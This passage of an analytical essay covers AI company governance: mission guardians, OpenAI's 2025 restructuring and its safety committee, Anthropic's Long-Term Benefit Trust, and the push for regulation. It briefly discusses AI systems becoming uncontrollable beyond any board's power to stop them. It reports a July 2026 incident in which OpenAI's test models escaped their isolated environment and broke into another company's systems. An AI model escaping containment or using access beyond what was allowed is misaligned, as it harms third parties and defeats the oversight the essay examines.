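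Directors who are independent of investors and executives have less reason to neglect the mission, but they may still have no reason to pursue it. Tallarita's third lesson is that companies also need ways to "encourage directors to pursue the social goal". His suggestions include outside scrutiny of the board's decisions and incentives tied to the social purpose.

The Harvard Law Review chapter examines one such incentive for executives and staff, an award of shares that grows if the company meets its safety goals and shrinks if it doesn't. Whoever measured safety would have great influence over everyone's pay. These awards typically run for three years, but harm from today's research might appear decades later. Experience with ESG targets is also discouraging. Research by Adam Badawi and Robert Bartlett, cited in the chapter, found that executives nearly always meet them.

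In his fourth lesson, Tallarita saw more hope in making safety profitable. He wrote that an "alliance with the profit motive" was the best chance for private governance of AI safety, if such governance is achievable at all. Gatti notes that Tallarita offered no overall plan for achieving it. The approach should work where customers themselves would suffer the harm. A bank, for example, will pay more for a model that does not leak its clients' data. Like enlightened shareholder value, the approach is much less promising for a small risk of a disaster that would fall mainly on outsiders, because no customer is paying to protect them.

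Some scholars have proposed loans that would make it costly to abandon a mission. A company might not have to repay its debt if it met its social goals, or cheap debt might turn into shares if the founders gave up the mission, reducing the existing owners' stakes. Tallarita mainly doubts that anyone would lend on these terms. Startups raise money from wealthy individuals and institutions, only some of whom would accept a lower return for a social purpose.

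Tallarita's fifth lesson was that AI companies should seek more "cognitive distance" than ordinary companies do when choosing directors, meaning a greater difference between how AI developers and the outsiders on the board see the technology's risks. He thought the board that dismissed Altman might have had too little of it because it contained many AI experts, and that the new board, with its more conventional business figures, might have too little as well. He also wanted boards to reward directors for putting in time and for open-minded discussion.

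This advice addresses only part of what went wrong in 2023. The directors who dismissed Altman already disagreed with him, but by their own account they lacked information. Outsiders who knew less about the technology would depend even more on the chief executive for information, unless they had their own advisers.

### When a board can no longer stop the system

All five lessons assume that someone can still stop a dangerous system. Tallarita warns that this may not be true, and he explains why using the theory of incomplete contracts. No contract can foresee every situation, so it matters who holds the residual control rights, which are the rights to decide what happens to an asset when the contract does not say. For instance, if an AI model unexpectedly proved able to break into banks, the company's board could decide to withhold it even if the company's agreements did not mention the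 possibility.

According to Gatti, Tallarita sees these rights as corporate governance's main safeguard but doubts that they will work for AI. He asked what happens "if the AI becomes uncontrollable". A legal right to decide what a machine does is useless if no one can control the machine. Board Agenda reports that by then it would be too late for a safety-minded board to "pull the plug".

Tallarita concluded that innovations in corporate governance "cannot be a long-term substitute for the public governance of catastrophic risks". He thought they could help during a transition, but he wanted governments to adopt extraordinary legal controls like those on nuclear proliferation and biological hazards.

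A government could not switch off an uncontrollable system either, so the case for regulation depends on prevention. A government has an advantage over any single board because it can bind every company in its territory before one of them builds such a system. Employees who dislike a safety rule then cannot escape it by joining a domestic competitor. They could still move abroad, which is a reason to want international rules. Gatti thinks a multilateral approach would be most effective, though when he wrote in June 2024 he saw stringent regulation only in the European Union's AI Act.

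Like Bebchuk and Tallarita, Gatti thinks directors' incentives favour investors. Until someone finds better incentives, he argues, the only workable remedy companies could adopt on their own is to write more specific contracts that impose social duties on the board. For example, stakeholders might appoint directors with a veto over sensitive matters, or gain the right to sue. Gatti doubts that corporate lawyers will press for such terms, since managers and investors pay them, and there are no precedents to follow.

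Specific contracts also work best against foreseen dangers, whereas residual control rights matter most for unforeseen ones. Hart and Zingales had already concluded that founders probably cannot write a charter that settles a company's choices in advance, because future circumstances are too hard to describe. OpenAI's reorganisation of October 2025 may be an example of detailed rules that do not do what they were meant to do. Goldblatt, in *The Inverted Benefit Corporation*, calls the result the most elaborate mission-control design among the leading AI companies, but argues that it "fires on the wrong triggers". None of the terms Gatti lists would prevent employees from resigning.

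### How the argument changed between 2020 and 2023

Tallarita recommended public regulation both in 2020 and after the OpenAI crisis, but he was explaining a different failure each time. Much of Bebchuk and Tallarita's 2020 argument was based on how shareholder votes and stock pay influence directors, and OpenAI had designed its structure so that neither would influence the nonprofit's directors.

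OpenAI's structure kept out shareholder votes completely, but its rules let a minority of directors hold financial stakes. At the 2026 trial, Brockman testified that his stake was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026), and Reuters (2026) reported that Sutskever put his at about $7 billion, though OpenAI was worth far less in 2023. Bloomberg Government reported that Altman confirmed he had an indirect interest through the startup investor Y Combinator, but he has repeatedly said that he holds no direct stake. A minority of a six-person board is at most two people, so if Brockman and Sutskever already held their stakes in November 2023, the rule barred the three independent directors from holding any.

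Those three could not have dismissed Altman without Sutskever's vote. The dismissal is evidence that directors whom investors cannot remove will sometimes defy them, and that even a director with a lot of money at stake may join in. The 2020 article was about ordinary public companies, so the dismissal does not refute it, but it is a reason to doubt that the article's account of incentives applies to every board.

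The reversal does not confirm the 2020 article either, because that article described leaders who would not choose to act against shareholders. OpenAI's directors did act against their investors' wishes, but then lacked the practical power to hold out. The pressure on them came from a job offer, a threatened walkout and dependence on one supplier, and would have existed even if none of them had owned shares. Tallarita's 2023 article extends the earlier argument from leaders who lack the incentive to protect others to leaders who lack the power, but the evidence for this extension is a single crisis.

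Employees are the hardest group to fit into the earlier account, in which stakeholders have no votes and "no other tool to influence the election of directors". OpenAI's staff had no votes, yet, siding with the investors, they helped to force out most of the board within five days. Their success strengthens Bebchuk and Tallarita's doubts about reserving board seats for employees. More than nine in ten of the staff supported the letter, so directors elected by employees would almost certainly have voted to bring Altman back.

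## Whether mission guardians do too little or too much

Tallarita feared that directors with a social mission would give way to people who want profit. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, and Idan Reiter, a doctoral candidate there, agree that this can happen but warn that such directors may also go too far. They use the term "mission guardians" for self-appointed directors or trustees who can put a company's mission above its investors' wishes.

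A company that wants profit can pay its directors in shares and let shareholders replace them. Nobody can write a similar contract for benefiting humanity, because nobody can measure how well a director has done it. A company with that mission can only protect its guardians from removal, which protects careless or misguided guardians as much as good ones. If guardians overreach, investors, staff or business partners may react in ways that leave the mission worse off than if the guardians had done nothing. Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble", meaning that the guardians harm investors and also bring about the opposite of what they wanted. Harm to investors alone would not be a failure, since guardians who give up profit for the mission are doing their job.

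### Ben & Jerry's

In 2000 the consumer goods company Unilever bought the Vermont ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's and agreed to give it a board on which nine of the eleven directors chose their own colleagues and successors. They had primary responsibility for the social mission and the integrity of the brand, while Unilever controlled finance and operations and appointed the chief executive. For two decades the two sides kept their disputes private. According to the board, Unilever dropped a plan to close a Vermont factory in 2008 after the directors objected. If so, the mission guardians won the kind of protection for a local community that Bebchuk and colleagues rarely found in their study of company sales.

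In July 2021, over Unilever's objections, the directors had Ben & Jerry's announce that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. They considered sales in the occupied Palestinian territories inconsistent with the company's values. At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, and the licensee sued. Unilever settled in June 2022 by giving him permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names, so the directors' attempt to end the sales made them permanent. In 2025 Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate company, which imposed term limits that forced out the board's chair and two other directors. The remaining independent directors then resigned.

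Fried discloses that he has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper. Some of the damage that he and Reiter describe is hard to attribute to the guardians. Unilever lost almost $10 billion in market value around the time of the announcement, but it had also published disappointing results. By fighting, the directors also got Unilever to promise $5 million for human rights groups and, later, $2 million a year for Palestinian almond farmers, although they sued again in 2024, claiming that it had not kept its word.

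### What the two failures have in common

Fried and Reiter interpret OpenAI's crisis the same way. One director reportedly said that "the destruction of the company could be consistent with the board's mission". The directors risked the investors' entire investment, yet Altman stayed and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board. Murati and Sutskever, whom press reports described as among the more safety-minded leaders, later left to found competing companies.

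How much harm the directors did depends on what would have happened if they had not dismissed Altman. He would have remained chief executive anyway, so his return shows that they failed but not that they made things worse. The main harm was the departures, though Fried and Reiter say only that the crisis may well have caused or hastened those of Murati and Sutskever. Investors came close to heavy losses but lost little, since by February 2024 employees could sell shares at close to the valuation planned before the dismissal.

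The guardians at both companies attempted more than they had the power to do, because Unilever controlled Ben & Jerry's operations and OpenAI's staff could leave. Fried and Reiter themselves suggest that the Ben & Jerry's directors may have misunderstood the limits of their power. The two cases therefore fit Tallarita's account, in which commercial pressure defeats the mission, about as well as they fit the claim that guardians have too much freedom. Fried and Reiter usefully add that a failed attempt to resist can do more harm than not resisting.

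The sample is also tiny. Fried and Reiter know of only three companies whose guardians can override outside investors for a mission sharply at odds with profit, and Anthropic is the third. They leave out Patagonia and Bosch, which have no outside investors, and Hershey and the drug company Novo Nordisk, because the charitable bodies that control those two depend on their profits. The exclusions are reasonable, but they leave only two failures to generalise from, and one of those came after twenty years of tolerable cooperation.

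Fried and Reiter don't claim that guardians always fail. In a footnote, they say they don't know whether it is socially desirable for OpenAI to have guardians whom investors cannot remove. Yet they conclude that their analysis strengthens the case against such guardians. Their evidence is much stronger support for a warning to investors than for a judgment about what is good for society.

### OpenAI's restructuring of October 2025

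In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a PBC in which the nonprofit would hold a large stake but lose control. It needed the consent of the attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it operates. After talking to them, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in control, and it completed the revised plan on 28 October 2025.

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the new company and the sole right to appoint its directors. Holders of two-thirds of the other shares can remove up to a third of the directors in any twelve months, but the Foundation chooses the replacements. Investors' returns are no longer capped. In most matters, the directors have a PBC's ordinary duty to balance profit against other interests. But on safety and security, the charter requires them to "solely consider the Mission" and forbids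 them to consider stockholders' financial interests.

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can demand safeguards or halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's risk thresholds. The committee's chair cannot sit on the PBC's board. California Attorney General Rob Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that his office had secured concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized".

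These terms go further than those of the benefit corporations that Bebchuk and Tallarita doubted in 2020, where shareholders elect the directors and directors may always give weight to profit. The weak point is enforcement, which falls mainly to the two attorneys general because the public cannot sue OpenAI's directors for neglecting the mission. Fried and Reiter cite a 2024 article in which Tallarita noted that such officials are too busy and understaffed to supervise nonprofits adequately.

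Fried and Reiter think the restructuring left the guardians as free to harm investors as they were in 2023, but they doubt that the present directors will do so soon. OpenAI presumably chose these directors because it expected them to behave differently from the old board. Its engineers can still leave, and holding back one company achieves less now that others have caught up. Fried and Reiter expect the risk to grow over decades, as successors with unpredictable concerns take over. Their short-run prediction is much the same as Tallarita's, so a few years without harm to OpenAI's investors would be consistent with both views.

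### Anthropic's Trust and the investor kill switch

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, created the Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to guard its mission. The Trust has up to five trustees, who have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their successors after consulting the company. It appoints a majority of the directors but cannot veto a release or a merger. The directors may consider profit even on questions of safety. By April 2026 the Trust had appointed four of the seven directors, but one of them was Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, so the outsiders it had chosen were a minority of the board.

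Anthropic also has what Fried and Reiter call a "kill switch", which lets a large majority of stockholders change the terms of the Trust without the trustees' consent. The stockholders could therefore presumably dismiss the trustees and the directors the trustees appointed. When Fried and Reiter wrote, Anthropic had not disclosed how large the majority must be.

They argue that the threat discourages unreasonable behaviour, and that investors would be unlikely to use the switch if humanity were really in danger. But investors and trustees may well disagree about whether the danger is real. A trustee who blocks a lucrative product because of a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster could easily look unreasonable to the people who lose money. Gioino (2026) reports in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that Fried acknowledged nobody has yet tested the arrangement.

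A made-up example shows when a kill switch would be good for society. Suppose one of every ten AI releases is dangerous and causes society a loss of *H* unless someone stops it, while stopping a safe release causes a loss of 5. Guardians whom investors cannot remove have a 0.8 chance of stopping the dangerous release, but they also wrongly stop three of the nine safe ones, so the expected loss over ten releases is 0.2*H* + 15. Guardians who fear removal never stop a safe release but have only a 0.4 chance of stopping the dangerous one, so the expected loss is 0.6*H*.

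The two costs are equal when *H* is 37.5. If *H* is 20, the kill switch is better for society, with a cost of 12 instead of 19. If *H* is 1,000, it is much worse, with a cost of 600 instead of 215. Neither the ice cream dispute nor the OpenAI crisis provides any information about the size of *H*.

Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public may also change who has control. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, the company says the Trust will still elect a majority of the directors. A company owned by the seven co-founders will receive one special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors. Employees will receive shares that vote only on certain matters. Public shareholders therefore could not elect any director against the founders' wishes.

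Fried and Reiter had expected a listing to weaken the founders. In February 2026 the seven founders owned about 13% of Anthropic, and new shares would reduce that percentage, making it harder for them to stop other investors from using the switch. If the founders' special share counts in a vote to change the Trust, outside investors will never be able to use the switch without them. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If he is right, Anthropic's executives and staff will have a formal way to do what OpenAI's did in 2023 by threatening to resign.

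### The record since the restructuring

Zico Kolter, the professor who chairs the SSC, testified in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, that its requests for more information had caused other delays, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers and campaigners who consider the restructuring a major loss for the public, welcomes this but notes that it is unknown when and why the committee made the requests.

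Kolter's testimony is evidence against the view that the guardians do nothing. It is weaker evidence that they could stop a product worth billions, since a short delay may cost the company little. The lack of pushback could mean that executives respect the committee, or that it has never asked for anything they strongly opposed. The delays also show that guardians can intervene without provoking a crisis like the one in 2023.

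Other evidence suggests the guardians are doing too little. When Not For Private Gain published its report in September, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the PBC's board. The campaigners found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff to help the SSC, whose members are part-time directors. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". OpenAI has not published the SSC's contractual rights or explained which decisions count as safety and security.

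In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into another company's systems. OpenAI said that its Safety and Security Committee would oversee the investigation. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether the committee knew about earlier warning signs or had any part in the decisions that led to the incident. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether the committee was inactive.

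On 9 September Paul Christiano, a safety researcher and one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Trust, became the second director to serve only on the Foundation's board. His appointment met a condition of the restructuring about six weeks before the deadline. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, reported for a Ukrainian news site that he also joined the SSC, which has the final say on releases. The Foundation's other nine directors still sit on both boards, according to the campaign page *OpenAI Report Card*. They include the heads of the banks Nubank and BNY. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, linked their appointments to a possible listing in 2027.

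OpenAI must also publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year. The first was due around the end of October 2026, but OpenAI does not appear to have published it by early December. In November OpenAI began letting four outside organisations examine its safeguards and monitoring from within the company, as it announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Tallarita had recommended outside scrutiny in 2023, though he wanted it applied to the board's decisions.

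According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. If the SSC ordered the pause, it would be good evidence in the guardians' favor. But executives can also stop a training run, so the pause alone does not show that the guardians did anything.

A listing would put more pressure on the structure. Scripps News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026) reports that OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork in June. Fried told Gioino that if the structure lowered the share price, he would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask the attorneys general to change the 2025 agreement.

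Goldblatt argues in an abstract on LexBlog that leaders' convictions matter more than legal structure. In February 2026 Anthropic resisted demands from the US Department of Defense at great commercial risk, while OpenAI, which has the more elaborate structure, did not visibly resist. But Fried and Reiter cite a report from the same month that Anthropic had relaxed a safety policy because of competition. Anthropic had previously paused work on models that it might classify as dangerous, but it would now continue that work if a competitor released a comparable model.

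### Whether private promises weaken the demand for law

Fried and Reiter agree with Tallarita that governments should not rely on companies to appoint strong guardians voluntarily. They add that guardians at one or two companies would achieve little, because competitors would take up any profitable project those companies abandoned. Bebchuk and Tallarita had also predicted in 2020 that companies' promises would reduce the pressure for regulation.

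At OpenAI, an early promise gave public officials more power. Because OpenAI had begun as a charity, the two attorneys general could bargain over its restructuring, which they could not have done with a company that had always been an ordinary business. Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions that they obtained. But several of the main concessions rely on OpenAI's own directors to supervise the company. Officials may have accepted this private oversight in place of direct rules, which would be closer to what Bebchuk and Tallarita predicted.

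Years of promises have not ended demands for AI regulation. Curi (2026), in *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds*, reported in September that both parties were intensifying efforts to regulate AI across the United States. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, California's attorney general is investigating the July incident, and in October the Federal Trade Commission demanded safety documents from OpenAI and Anthropic. Some of this activity is a response to the incident, so the promises may have had some effect before it.

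AI companies have also asked for laws. In June, OpenAI (2026) included the safety and accountability of advanced models in its policy agenda. After the July incident, it urged California's governor to strengthen SB 53, the state's AI safety law, with shutdown controls and independent audits. These requests complicate the claim that companies make promises to avoid regulation.

But a company can support regulation and still try to limit it. In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic called this wording imprecise and said it would revise it.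 Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress.

Laws can in turn affect what companies promise. Under SB 53, OpenAI faces penalties if it breaks the safety framework it published in May 2026 to comply with the law. Not For Private Gain points out that this framework is narrower than OpenAI's older voluntary one. For example, the voluntary framework commits OpenAI to working with outside evaluators, whereas the newer one says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input". The difference is what one would expect if companies promise less when a promise becomes enforceable, though it does not show what OpenAI's motives were.

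None of this measures how much regulation there would have been without the promises. Lévesque (2026) observes in *Public Good or Private Gain?* that the leading AI companies all claim to benefit humanity, so there is no comparable group of companies that made no such promise. An experiment could test part of Bebchuk and Tallarita's prediction by telling some voters or legislators about a company's safety commitments and comparing their support for regulation with that of others who were not told.
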